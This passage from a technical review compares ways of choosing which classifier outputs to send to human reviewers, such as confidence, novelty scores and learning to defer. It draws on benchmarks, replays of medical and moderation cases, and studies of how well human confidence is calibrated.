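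Good calibration does not guarantee a useful review queue. If a model is right 70% of the time and every answer gets a score of 70%, calibration is perfect, but the score cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. Agreement also fails when a model has a consistent misconception, because it will give the same wrong answer ten times. All three methods measure confidence, so none directly shows whether a question is unlike the training data.

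### The benchmark of Jaeger and colleagues

Before 2022, researchers mostly tested confidence scores on familiar images and novelty scores on how well they picked out unfamiliar ones. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) objected to this separate testing because researchers working on either kind of score claimed the same goal of catching a classifier's errors. A novelty score could get full credit for flagging an unusual image that the classifier had labelled correctly. They therefore tested both kinds of score on the same task.

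Their measure is the error rate among the answers a system keeps, averaged over all possible thresholds. Suppose a classifier gets one of four images wrong. If the score ranks that image as the least trustworthy, the error rate is 0% when the system keeps one, two or three answers and 25% when it keeps all four, for an average of 6%. If the score ranks it as the most trustworthy, the rates are 100%, 50%, 33% and 25%, for an average of 52%. A more accurate classifier also gets a better result, so a method cannot get a good result by making additional errors that are easy to detect.

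The benchmark covered tissue slides, animal photos from automatic cameras and several standard image collections. The table compares confidence with Mahalanobis distance for a vision transformer (a type of network) already trained on a large general collection of images. Lower values are better.

| Test images | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, familiar | 1.4% | 2.1% |
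| CIFAR-100, with noise, blur and similar damage | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100, unseen subtypes of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Tissue slides, shifted from the training data | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100, with new classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-100, with house numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Confidence did better than distance in all 12 tests that used familiar images or the milder kinds of shift. Distance did better in most of the tests with new classes, usually by a few percentage points or less. Across the whole benchmark, no method consistently beat confidence or its Monte Carlo dropout version. Jaeger and colleagues also checked whether the different measures of uncertainty follow theory, which predicts that disagreement does best on shifted data, and found no clear pattern.

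When the top logit is far above the rest, a computer may round the probability to exactly 100%, and all such cases then tie. On CIFAR-10, this rounding lowered the chance that confidence ranked a random error by the transformer as less trustworthy than a random correct answer, from 95% at 64-bit precision to 86% at the standard 32-bit precision. Rounding may therefore partly explain some reports of weak results for confidence.

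### Tests from 2026

That last measure, the chance that a score ranks a random error as riskier than a random correct answer, is called AUROC. An uninformative score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. In a small test on familiar CIFAR-10 photographs, *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) measured an AUROC of 0.923 for both confidence and entropy and 0.822 for distance to the average of the predicted class. Distance therefore ranked the correct answer as riskier than the error about 18% of the time, compared with about 8% for confidence. The test used one network and a simpler distance than Mahalanobis, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the earlier results.

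Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, mixed familiar and unfamiliar images in the same test, as a deployed system would encounter them. They counted an accepted answer as an error if the classifier mislabelled a familiar image or the image was of an unfamiliar kind. "Near" images are close to the training classes, and "far" images include textures and, in the CIFAR-100 test, handwritten digits. The figures are again average error rates among accepted answers.

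| Training data and unfamiliar images | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near | 20.3% | 34.0% | 22.1% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 36.8% | 46.5% | 34.7% |
| ImageNet, near | 24.1% | 25.2% | 26.1% |
| ImageNet, far | 9.8% | 9.9% | 10.3% |

ImageNet is a much larger collection with a thousand classes. The error rates depend partly on how many unfamiliar images each test contains, so figures can be compared only within a row. Confidence scores did best in three of the four rows, even though the tests counted every unfamiliar image as an error, which should favour novelty scores.

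Confidence is worse at finding errors when something directly distorts it. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) compared it with a consistency score, which measures how much the label and the confidence change when an image is altered in six mild ways, such as slight rotation or blurring. On undamaged images, consistency was worse than confidence at finding errors for every family of networks, and for one group it needed 8 to 15 times as much computation. Consistency helped on images with added noise, but the benefit did not carry over to kinds of damage that the researchers had not used when fitting the method.

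They also tested images that an attacker had altered to fool the classifier. Consistency separated these from clean images with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. An AUROC below 0.5 means the classifier was usually more confident about the altered images, so a confidence trigger would have sent reviewers the clean ones first.

### Drift over time

Gradual change poses a different problem, because old data can make a case look familiar after conditions have changed. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) studied systems that recommend films, predict online purchases and prioritise patients. In the film data, one score was the number of past observations, which resembles a novelty score because it measures how much data the system has to work with. It worked well when the main problem was missing data, as with new users.

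Doku then tested the film recommender on ratings from a later period. If a score is good, accuracy among the accepted predictions should rise or stay level each time the threshold becomes stricter. When the score was the number of observations, accuracy fell at three steps, which is no better than accepting predictions at random. One reason may be that viewers with hundreds of old ratings had since changed tastes. With ensemble disagreement and information about how recent the data were, accuracy fell at only one or two steps. These are small counts from a single dataset, but they suggest that measures of familiarity should depend on recent data.

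Doku also tested classifiers trained to recognise "exceptional" cases, where the system's past predictions had been far off. Their AUROC dropped from 0.71 on the training data to about 0.62 on shifted data, so past exceptions did not predict later ones well.

### False alarms and missed errors

Novelty scores can fail by flagging harmless oddities. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) mixed CIFAR-10 photographs with pictures of house numbers and ranked them all by how improbable they were under a model of the photographs. The 150 images ranked most novel were all ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, so an organisation that could review only 150 images would have seen nothing but familiar material. Another score of this type tended to pick out visually simple photographs, which suggests that such scores can respond to an image's complexity instead of its subject. The paper's proposed method put mostly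 house numbers at the top.

Even a perfect novelty detector would flag cases that need no review. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) examined networks that outline organs and tumours on scans, and found that they handled some scans well even though those scans differed from the training data.

The second way novelty scores fail is by missing errors on cases that look familiar. In the same study, networks failed on several kidney tumour and COVID-19 scans from the same source as the training data. A novelty score would also miss the faint haze from the earlier examples, which is ambiguous but not unusual.

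### Combining the two scores

Since the scores miss different errors, it makes sense to use both. The simplest way is to accept an answer only if familiarity and confidence each pass a threshold. Li, Sha and colleagues tested this with confidence and nearest-neighbour distance. On ImageNet with far images, the average error rate fell from 9.8% with confidence alone to 7.9% with both. On CIFAR-100 with near images, it fell only from 20.3% to 19.7%.

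These figures overstate the benefit of combining the two scores because, for each share of familiar images accepted, the researchers chose the pair of thresholds that worked best on the test images themselves. They could always switch the novelty threshold off, so the pair could not do worse than confidence alone. In a fairer test, Li, Sha and colleagues set the thresholds in advance, using CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar material, and then tested the system with handwritten digits. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a system accepts many correct answers and few wrong ones. Confidence scored 24.4, a novelty score based on the network's internal activity scored 24.9, and the two together scored 26.0. With thresholds chosen in hindsight, the pair would have scored 31.9. Combining the scores therefore gained about one point over the better single score, while not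 knowing what kind of novelty to expect lowered the combined score by almost six.

Other methods merge the scores into a single number. *VOLTA* (2026) describes two, SIRC and Density-Softmax. SIRC adjusts confidence using a second signal. Density-Softmax modifies the softmax step with an estimate of how common a case is, so that the probabilities become more even for cases far from the training data. According to *VOLTA*, SIRC matches or beats confidence across datasets and networks. In the tests by Li, Sha and colleagues, however, SIRC beat confidence on CIFAR-100 but was slightly worse on ImageNet.

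Combining scores can also make error detection worse. Gogulapati used logistic regression to weight confidence, entropy and distance on 1,000 images that included 76 errors. Adding distance reduced the AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881. Logistic regression is fitted to give accurate error probabilities, which doesn't guarantee the best ranking of cases, and AUROC measures ranking. The test also included only familiar kinds of image, so it couldn't show whether distance helps to catch errors on unfamiliar ones. An organisation that wants to catch both kinds of error can check two separate thresholds more easily than a combined score, because it can see how many reviews each threshold uses and how many errors each one finds.

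### Unequal errors between groups

Sending the least confident cases to reviewers usually makes the remaining answers more accurate on average, but some groups benefit much less than others. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this on five datasets in which classifiers tend to rely on misleading shortcuts. One task was to find fluid around the lung on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, some of whom may still need a diagnosis and treatment.

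In a language task, the classifier had to judge how two sentences were related. When the system kept only the most confident half of its answers, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. In a task that involved identifying hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst group fell as the confidence threshold rose, because the classifier was more likely to be wrong about people in that group when it was more confident.

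An answer's margin is the classifier's confidence, measured from zero for a coin toss, with a minus sign if the answer is wrong. In an invented example with two groups, the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 in the first group and on −0.5 in the second. The system accepts answers with a margin above 1 or below −1.

| Group | Accuracy on all answers | Accuracy on accepted answers | Share accepted |
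|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| Centred on −0.5 | 31% | 18% | 38% |

In the second group, most of the curve lies on the wrong side of zero, so the stricter threshold removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Jones and colleagues proved that for a broad class of symmetric curves, a group's accuracy before any escalation determines whether a stricter threshold helps or harms that group. They also found that classifiers trained to be about equally accurate in every group improved for all groups as the threshold rose, but this training requires knowing each case's group.

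Later work found similar gaps. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), a system predicted whether people had high incomes and withheld its uncertain predictions. Among the predictions it kept, the rate of missed high earners differed by up to 40 percentage points between white men and black women. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that uncertainty tends to be concentrated in groups with little training data. Reviewers will then see more cases from those groups, which could help or harm the groups depending on how well the reviewers judge the cases.

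The share of cases escalated is sometimes similar across groups. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), a system for predicting students' performance withheld 19–22% of predictions for each gender category, but the share differed by age, at 15–18% for younger students and 22–29% for older ones. Even when the shares are equal, the answers that the system keeps can be less accurate for some groups than for others, which was the problem Jones and colleagues identified. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends reporting results separately for each group. It also warns that an institution could use uncertainty as an excuse to withhold decisions from people it would rather not serve.

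A novelty trigger might not close these gaps. It might flag patients whose X-rays look unusual, but an X-ray showing fluid and no chest tube contains nothing rare in itself.

### The missing reviewer

These benchmarks don't test what happens to an image after the system sets it aside. This assumes either that the reviewer is always right or that there is no reviewer and withholding an answer is good enough. In the earlier example with 1,000 cases, the confidence trigger would score best on such a benchmark because it catches the most AI errors, even though it gains the least from review.

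*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) came somewhat closer to measuring what a review could achieve. The researchers used images that many people had labelled, including a version of CIFAR-10 with about fifty labels per photograph. If people disagree about an image, even the best possible predictor will sometimes be wrong. The researchers subtracted this unavoidable loss from the classifier's expected loss and called the remainder regret. They then ranked 14 methods by how well each identified images with high regret, and compared this ranking with those from other tests.

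On CIFAR-10, the methods that best detected novelty were not the ones that best found regret. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 for near images and 0.04 for far ones, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The rankings for ordinary error detection and regret were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.96. These two rankings can differ much more when most of the remaining loss is unavoidable. On one set of tree images, where the networks had learned from the full range of people's labels, their correlation was only 0.25.

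Paplhám and colleagues measured regret only on familiar kinds of image, so their results do not show that novelty scores miss avoidable errors on unfamiliar ones. Regret also compares the classifier with an ideal predictor, and a radiologist may do much worse than that predictor on a faint haze. To find out which errors a real reviewer would correct, researchers would need human decisions on the same cases.

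## Replays of past cases: medical images and online comments

A replay includes human reviewers by using decisions they have already made. For each trigger, researchers replace the AI's answers with the recorded human answers in the top-ranked cases, up to the review budget, and count the remaining errors against a reference answer. The cases, reviewers and budget stay the same, so any difference in errors comes from the ranking.

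Suppose an AI gets 80 of 1,000 cases wrong and there is time to review 100. A confidence trigger picks 100 cases that include 30 of the errors. On a benchmark, the trigger would get credit for all 30. A replay might show that the reviewer corrected 18 of them but got four of the 70 cases wrong that the AI had right, so the number of errors falls by only 14, to 66.

### Chest X-rays and the cost of a missed disease

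Shah and colleagues paired each of their five radiologists with each of five conditions: a partly collapsed lung, an enlarged heart, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus), fluid in the lungs and fluid around them. This gave 25 replays. They used 30% of the 500 X-rays to adjust the classifier's probabilities and the other 350 or so for the test.

A statistical model, fitted on other X-rays, combined the radiologist's reading with the classifier's probability, and the simulated hospital then chose the action with the higher expected score. When missed diseases and false alarms counted equally, a correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one earned nothing. In a second setting, a missed disease counted five times as much as a false alarm, so treating a sick patient earned 5 points and leaving a healthy one untreated earned 1. A third setting reversed these values.

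The table gives the average gain per X-ray at a 10% budget. Boundary regret is the expected benefit of getting the radiologist's reading. "Distance to threshold" ranks X-rays by how close their predicted probability is to the point where treatment becomes worthwhile, closest first. "Residual expertise" ranks them by how much a reading should improve the predicted probability, whether or not the decision changes.

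| Ranking | Equal costs | Missed disease costs 5 times as much | False alarm costs 5 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary regret | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.003 |
| Distance to threshold | 0.074 | 0.097 | 0.003 |
| Entropy | 0.074 | 0.077 | 0.000 |
| Residual expertise | 0.046 | 0.061 | 0.000 |
| Random choice | 0.039 | 0.053 | 0.001 |
| Learning to defer | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.001 |

When both kinds of error counted equally, boundary regret produced 88 more correct decisions per 1,000 X-rays, using 100 reviews. Entropy, a confidence trigger, produced 74 more. Distance to threshold gave the same result as entropy because equal weighting sets the threshold at 50%, and the probabilities nearest to 50% are also the least certain. Residual expertise did little better than random choice.

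The ranking of the methods changed when a missed disease was counted as five times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The treatment threshold fell to one in six, and distance to threshold almost caught up with boundary regret. Entropy did worse because it still ranked X-rays highest when their probabilities were near 50%, where a reading was now less likely to change the decision. The classifier treated nearly everyone by default at this threshold, so reviews mostly helped by sparing healthy patients unnecessary treatment. When unnecessary treatment was instead counted as five times as bad as a missed disease, hardly any review was worthwhile, because a radiologist's report of disease seldom raised the probability above the new threshold of five in six. In 18 of the 25 replays, boundary regret was zero for every X-ray.

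Shah and colleagues also ranked the X-rays as if both errors were equally serious, then scored the results with missed disease weighted five times as heavily. Using the wrong stakes for the ranking reduced the gain at a 10% budget from 0.100 to 0.070. At budgets of up to 20%, the two rankings had no X-rays in common.

The size of these gains partly reflects a weak classifier. Reviewing random X-rays added 39 correct decisions per 100 reviews, so the classifier must have been wrong on at least 39% of them. In the tenth of X-rays where it was least confident, reviews added 74 per 100, so it was wrong at least 74% of the time. A calibrated classifier would be wrong there about half the time. The researchers' adjustment could move probabilities towards or away from 50%, but only the model that combined the reading with the probability could correct a general lean towards one answer. Some of the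 measured gain may therefore come from recalibration rather than from the radiologist. Recalibration may also account for some of boundary regret's lead over entropy, because boundary regret uses the combined model to rank the X-rays and entropy does not.

That lead also shrank in a larger test with six versions of the classifier and eight radiologists. When errors were weighted equally, boundary regret gained 0.079 and entropy 0.076. When missed disease was weighted five times as heavily, boundary regret gained 0.083, entropy 0.069 and distance to threshold 0.067, so distance to threshold, which accounts for stakes by moving the threshold, no longer beat entropy.

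How well learning to defer worked depended on the type of model. The version in the table did worse than random choice when costs were equal, while a version using a small decision tree gained 0.080. Both had only 280 X-rays to learn from in each round, which fits the earlier point that this method needs many records.

Shah and colleagues did not test a novelty score. Their main classifier was trained on X-rays from the same source as those in the replay and had a label for each of the five conditions, so the replay provides little evidence about unfamiliar diseases.

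### Eye photographs and doctors' time

When an AI takes over some cases, doctors have more time for the rest. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, measured what doctors could achieve with that time in screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by high blood sugar. Doctors grade photographs of the back of the eye from 1 to 5, and a patient with a grade of 3 or more needs to see a specialist. Several doctors had graded each test photograph separately. Doctors had also discussed each photograph and agreed on a grade, which served as the reference.

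The researchers kept the total number of doctors' grades constant. With 1,000 photographs and 1,000 grades, each photograph can be graded by one doctor. If the algorithm decides 500 photographs alone, two doctors can grade each of the other 500. If it decides two thirds alone, three doctors can grade each of the rest, and the majority decides. If doctors were wrong 10% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority of three would be wrong 2.8% of the time. In practice, doctors tend to struggle with the same photographs, so the benefit is smaller.

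Doctors working alone made errors on about 5.5% of photographs and the algorithm on about 4%. The best division of photographs between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%, or five fewer errors per 1,000 photographs than the algorithm alone. An individual doctor was more likely than the algorithm to be right on only about 5% of the photographs, so giving each case to a single doctor could help only a little. Raghu and colleagues found the best division by trying many on the test photographs, so a hospital that had to choose one in advance might do slightly worse.

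They compared two practical triggers. One was the algorithm's uncertainty, which is highest when it gives a 50% chance that the patient needs a specialist. The other used two additional networks, one to predict the algorithm's errors and one to predict the doctors', and escalated the photographs where doctors had the greatest expected advantage. Both triggers beat the algorithm alone and the doctors alone, and the additional networks did better than uncertainty. A ranking based on the actual error rates, which no hospital would have, did much better than either. The networks did not predict errors well enough to achieve most of the possible gain.

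The researchers trained the network for doctors' errors on disagreements between doctors. If two groups of doctors gave a photograph different grades, the researchers counted it as difficult for doctors. This method needs no reference answer, but it cannot reveal a mistake that all the doctors share, which is a real possibility with an unfamiliar disease.

The replay also shows how much a hospital could automate if it considered an algorithm's errors far worse than a doctor's. The algorithm made no errors on the 35% of photographs with the lowest uncertainty. The additional networks raised this error-free share to 44%. On a second set of photographs, where other doctors' grades served as the reference, the networks did not produce a larger error-free share than uncertainty did.

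### Mammograms

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) tests a confidence trigger with two thresholds on past exams. The AI scores each exam from 0 to 1. It declares exams below the lower threshold normal and those above the upper one suspicious, and a radiologist decides the rest. The researchers set the thresholds using exams from six German screening sites and tested them on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams from two other sites. They weighted the results to match the true proportion of cancers in screening.

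| Who decides | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared | Exams correctly cleared by the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Both, main thresholds | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Both, with more automatic clearing | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Both, with less automatic clearing | 91.8% | 92.6% | 44.5% |

The AI and the radiologist together did better on both measures than the average radiologist alone, even though the AI alone did worse on both. With the main thresholds, false alarms fell from 66 to 57 per 1,000 healthy women. The combination could do better because the AI was more accurate than the radiologist on the exams where it was confident. The other two rows show that an organisation still has to choose between finding more cancers, raising fewer false alarms and saving more of the radiologist's time.

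Routing by confidence still worked fairly well at the new sites, where both the patients and the radiologists were different. The share of cancers found rose by 2.6 percentage points there, compared with 4.0 at the original sites. But Leibig and colleagues tested only exams from three manufacturers' machines. They used exams from less common machines, about 12% of the collection, for training but not testing, so the result doesn't show how well the method works on an unfamiliar kind of image.

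The replay also assumes that the radiologist accepts every confident AI answer, including the wrong ones. In the proposed system, the radiologist could reject either a prefilled normal report or a warning about a suspicious exam. Vara, a company that develops AI for breast screening, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes CoDoC, a system that learns from past cases when to defer to clinicians. It finds the range of AI scores in which clinicians were more accurate than the AI, and escalates new cases in that range. Compared with British breast screening, where two readers examine each mammogram and a further opinion settles disagreements, CoDoC reduced false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. Google DeepMind (2023),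 which helped to develop it, described the medical setting as "hypothetical". Because CoDoC receives the AI's score but not the image, it can fail to escalate a novel case that gets a confident score.

Two other medical studies support learning when to defer. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* found that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, while the AI was better at diagnosing early liver scarring. A model that chose between them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, compared learning to defer with and without information about uncertainty. Both versions reached an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1 when diagnosing fluid around the lung, but the version with uncertainty information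 escalated 36% of patients instead of 69%.

### Online comments

Moderation systems often send people the comments that the AI rates most likely to be toxic. This trigger finds the worst comments but may waste reviews, because a moderator will usually agree that a comment rated 99% toxic should be removed. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared this trigger with an uncertainty trigger, which selects the comments with toxicity scores closest to 50% first.

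They trained classifiers on discussions between Wikipedia editors and tested them both on similar discussions and on comments from about 50 news sites. The budgets ranged from 0.1% to 20% of comments. No moderators took part. The researchers assumed that a moderator would always agree with the existing label, which gives a simple formula for the accuracy of the whole system:

Combined accuracy = AI's accuracy + share reviewed × AI's error rate on the reviewed comments

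If the AI is 95% accurate and moderators review 10% of comments, of which the AI had 30% wrong, the combined accuracy is 98%.

With the uncertainty trigger, the share of reviewed comments that the AI had misjudged rose by more than 30 percentage points. The trigger also made the combined system better at separating toxic comments from harmless ones at every review budget. On the Wikipedia discussions, changing the trigger helped more than any change of classifier.

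At large budgets, however, the toxicity trigger caught more errors per review. The classifiers wrongly flagged harmless comments more often than they missed toxic ones, and with a large enough budget, moderators get past the obviously toxic comments to the doubtful ones. The toxicity trigger overtook the uncertainty trigger at a smaller budget on the news sites, where only about 2.5% of comments were toxic, compared with nearly 10% on Wikipedia. Even there, the combined system separated toxic from harmless comments better with the uncertainty trigger.

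The news comments cover different topics and contain more unusual spellings and new words, so they also test confidence on less familiar material. The classifiers were much worse at detecting toxicity in these comments, and a standard classifier's AUROC dropped from 0.97 to 0.78. That classifier's uncertainty became only somewhat worse at identifying its errors. Kivlichan and colleagues did not try a novelty score, which might have picked out the unusual language directly.

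An organisation may still have reasons to review the most toxic comments. If its rules require a person to approve each removal, a comment rated 99% toxic stays online until a moderator sees it. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest reviewing a mix of highly toxic and highly uncertain comments in that situation. A toxicity score is only a rough guide to stakes, because it estimates how likely a comment is to be toxic, not how much harm it would do.

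### Skin conditions missing from the training data

The test by Guha Roy and colleagues most closely matches the problem a novelty trigger is meant to solve. They mixed 1,192 cases of the 26 familiar skin conditions with 937 cases of 65 conditions the classifier had never seen, and checked how well different scores separated the two groups.

Confidence reached an AUROC of 0.721, compared with only 0.681 for Mahalanobis distance. The researchers attribute distance's poor result to a lack of data. Their network represented each case with 512 features, and some conditions had too few examples to estimate how so many features vary together.

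They got better results by training the network on 1,111 cases of 68 other rare conditions as well as on the familiar conditions. One version put all the rare conditions under a single "unfamiliar" label. Another gave each rare condition its own label and added up their probabilities to get the novelty score. A high score meant that a case looked more like a rare condition in general than like any of the familiar ones.

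The last column of the table applies the results to a clinic with 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have an unfamiliar condition. It shows how many cases the clinic would have to review to catch 190 of those 200 patients.

| Score | AUROC | Familiar cases also flagged | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.681 | 90% | 913 |
| Confidence | 0.721 | 81% | 840 |
| One "unfamiliar" label | 0.756 | 72% | 768 |
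| A label for each rare condition | 0.794 | 66% | 717 |
| Best group of five networks | 0.830 | 61% | 681 |

Training on rare conditions helped, and training on more of them helped more. The AUROC was 0.731 with 17 rare conditions, barely above the score for confidence, and 0.774 with 34. But even with the best group of networks, the clinic would have to review two thirds of its patients. A clinic that could review only 10% of its patients would leave many unfamiliar conditions unreviewed.

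The best group of networks was also wrong on nearly 24% of the familiar cases. In the same clinic, that would mean about 190 errors among the 800 patients with familiar conditions, almost as many as among the 200 with unfamiliar ones. A novelty trigger is not designed to find those errors, so the clinic would also need to keep checking confidence.

High-risk unfamiliar conditions were easier to detect than lower-risk ones. The AUROC was 0.892 for high-risk conditions (those that can cause death or permanent harm), 0.814 for medium-risk conditions and 0.833 for low-risk ones. The test included only 64 high-risk cases, so the difference may partly reflect which conditions happened to be in it.

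Guha Roy and colleagues assigned penalties instead of replaying dermatologists' decisions: 1 for a wrong answer, 0.5 for withholding an answer on a familiar condition, and 0 for withholding one on an unfamiliar condition. Setting the last penalty to zero amounts to assuming that whoever sees the patient next always diagnoses the condition correctly.

The records needed for a fuller test may exist. Several dermatologists had diagnosed the cases, and the researchers combined their opinions into the reference label. They could treat one dermatologist's diagnosis as the review and use the others as the reference, much as Shah and colleagues did with X-rays. That would show whether a novelty trigger or a confidence trigger prevents more errors for the same number of reviews. None of the replays of X-rays, eye photographs, mammograms or comments made this comparison.

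### What past records leave out

A replay assumes people would give the same answers if cases were routed differently. In the mammography study, radiologists read the exams during ordinary screening, where almost all exams are normal. If the AI cleared 63% of exams first, radiologists would see a different mix and might read the remaining exams differently. Similarly, the eye study's records show what a second doctor would add, but not what the first doctor would do with twice as much time.

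The result also depends on how the system uses the reviewer's answer. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four equally likely diagnoses. A patient's vital signs narrow them down to two, and the medical history to a different two, with only one diagnosis in both pairs. An AI that sees only the vital signs is right half the time, and so is a doctor who knows only the history. Choosing between their answers cannot raise average accuracy above 50%, whichever cases the system escalates, but combining the vital signs with the history gives the right diagnosis every time. A replay that substitutes the doctor's answer for the AI's can therefore undervalue a review.

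The replay can also mark a correct radiologist as wrong, because Shah and colleagues counted a disease as present only if at least three of the other four radiologists had reported it. Suppose a disease is so subtle that each radiologist has a 50% chance of spotting it. The chance that at least three of four spot it is 5 in 16, or 31%. In the other 69% of cases, the replay counts the disease as absent and treats a radiologist's correct report as an error. This makes review look least valuable in difficult cases, where an expert who notices what others miss could be most useful.

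The mammography replay had biopsy results only for cancers that screening had found. It left out cancers that both original readers missed, so the AI could get no credit for detecting them. The eye study based its reference answers on discussion among doctors, which is better than a simple vote, but doctors looking at the same photograph can still agree on the wrong answer.

Past records contain few examples of rare diseases, so researchers can simulate novelty by leaving a known disease out of the model's training data. But the doctors in the replay will have seen that disease before, so their readings may overstate how well they would do with a disease that is new to them too.

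## Experiments on people: accuracy and calibration in rare and difficult cases

Doctors seldom record how sure they are of a diagnosis, so testing whether people are worst calibrated in unusual cases requires experiments. Most such experiments vary a case's difficulty rather than its rarity. Difficulty and rarity often go together, but some common diseases are hard to recognise and some rare ones are easy, so these experiments address the question only indirectly.

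### The hard-easy effect

In the standard experiment, people answer questions with two options, such as whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population. After each answer they state how likely it is to be right, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. To draw a calibration curve, researchers group the answers by stated confidence and plot the share of right answers in each group against that confidence. A perfectly calibrated person's curve follows the diagonal, and an overconfident person's curve lies below it. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) gives typical results in which people were right about 60% of the time when they said 70%, 75% of the time when they said 90%, and 80% of the time when they said they were certain.

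Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported in 1977 that people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. If it also holds for radiologists, their stated confidence will be too high on the X-rays they find hardest.

### Doctors on easy and difficult cases

In 2013 Meyer and colleagues tested 118 American general internists on four written cases, two easier and two harder. The doctors received each case in stages, starting with the patient's history and ending with a definitive test. At each stage they listed up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

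| Cases | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | 55.3% | 7.2 out of 10 |
| Harder | 5.8% | 6.4 out of 10 |

If a confidence rating of 6.4 out of 10 means a 64% chance of being right, the doctors were overconfident by 58 percentage points on the harder cases and by 17 on the easier ones. More confident doctors also asked for fewer additional tests. The doctors wanted more reference material for the harder cases, but according to *Bold and Wrong*, an article from the malpractice insurer CRICO, they mostly did not ask for more tests or consultations.

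With only two harder cases, the size of the gap depends a lot on which two the researchers picked. But other studies of health professionals had similar results. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* (2025), accuracy ranged from 35% to 70% across seven cases, while average confidence stayed between 6.1 and 7.2 out of 10. In *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* (2023), doctors had a median confidence of 8 out of 10 both in the 60 cases they solved and in the 51 they got wrong.

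Confidence sometimes falls as cases get harder. Physiotherapists in *Effect of Intolerance of Uncertainty and Resource Consumption on Therapeutic Strategies* (2025) rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 on an easy case and 62 on a medium one. But the share who chose the most popular diagnosis fell from 94% to 44%. Even if the most popular diagnosis was right in both cases, accuracy fell by 50 percentage points and confidence by only 14 points.

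### How much of the effect is an artefact

Random slips in reporting confidence can make a well-calibrated person look badly calibrated, an effect that Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) analysed in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*. Suppose a doctor feels 70% sure of 100 diagnoses, of which 70 are right, and 90% sure of another 100, of which 90 are right. One time in five, the doctor accidentally marks 90% instead of 70%, or the reverse. The diagnoses marked 90% then include 80 that the doctor felt 90% sure of, with 72 right, and 20 that the doctor felt 70% sure of, with 14 right. In total, 86% of them are right, which looks like overconfidence, while 74% of those marked 70% are right, which looks like underconfidence.

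Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, add two reasons why such noise would produce a hard-easy effect. First, the confidence scale runs from 50% to 100%, so noise can only raise the rating of someone who is purely guessing and only lower the rating of someone who is certain. Second, researchers use the same answers to decide which questions are hard and to measure overconfidence. Suppose people are 75% confident and have a 75% chance of being right on each question, but happen to score 70% on some quizzes and 80% on others. The quizzes with 70% scores will look hard and show five points of overconfidence, while those with 80% scores will look easy and show five points of underconfidence.

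Juslin and colleagues then compared 95 sets of results from questions that researchers had chosen with 35 from questions drawn at random from a defined pool, such as all the countries of the world. Average confidence was 73% in both. Accuracy was 72% on the random questions but 64% on the chosen ones, perhaps because quiz writers like surprising facts that a sensible guess would get wrong. Difficulty did not fully explain the greater overconfidence on the chosen questions. Among hard sets with an average accuracy of 65%, people were overconfident by 10 points on the chosen questions and by 5 on the random ones.

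For random questions that people answered with 50% accuracy, the uncorrected results predicted about 12 points of overconfidence. After Juslin and colleagues corrected their own laboratory's data for both problems, the prediction fell to 3 points. In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle (2009) derived mathematically when the hard-easy effect must appear and concluded that all types of judges will show it in almost all realistic situations. Observing the effect is therefore little evidence about how people think.

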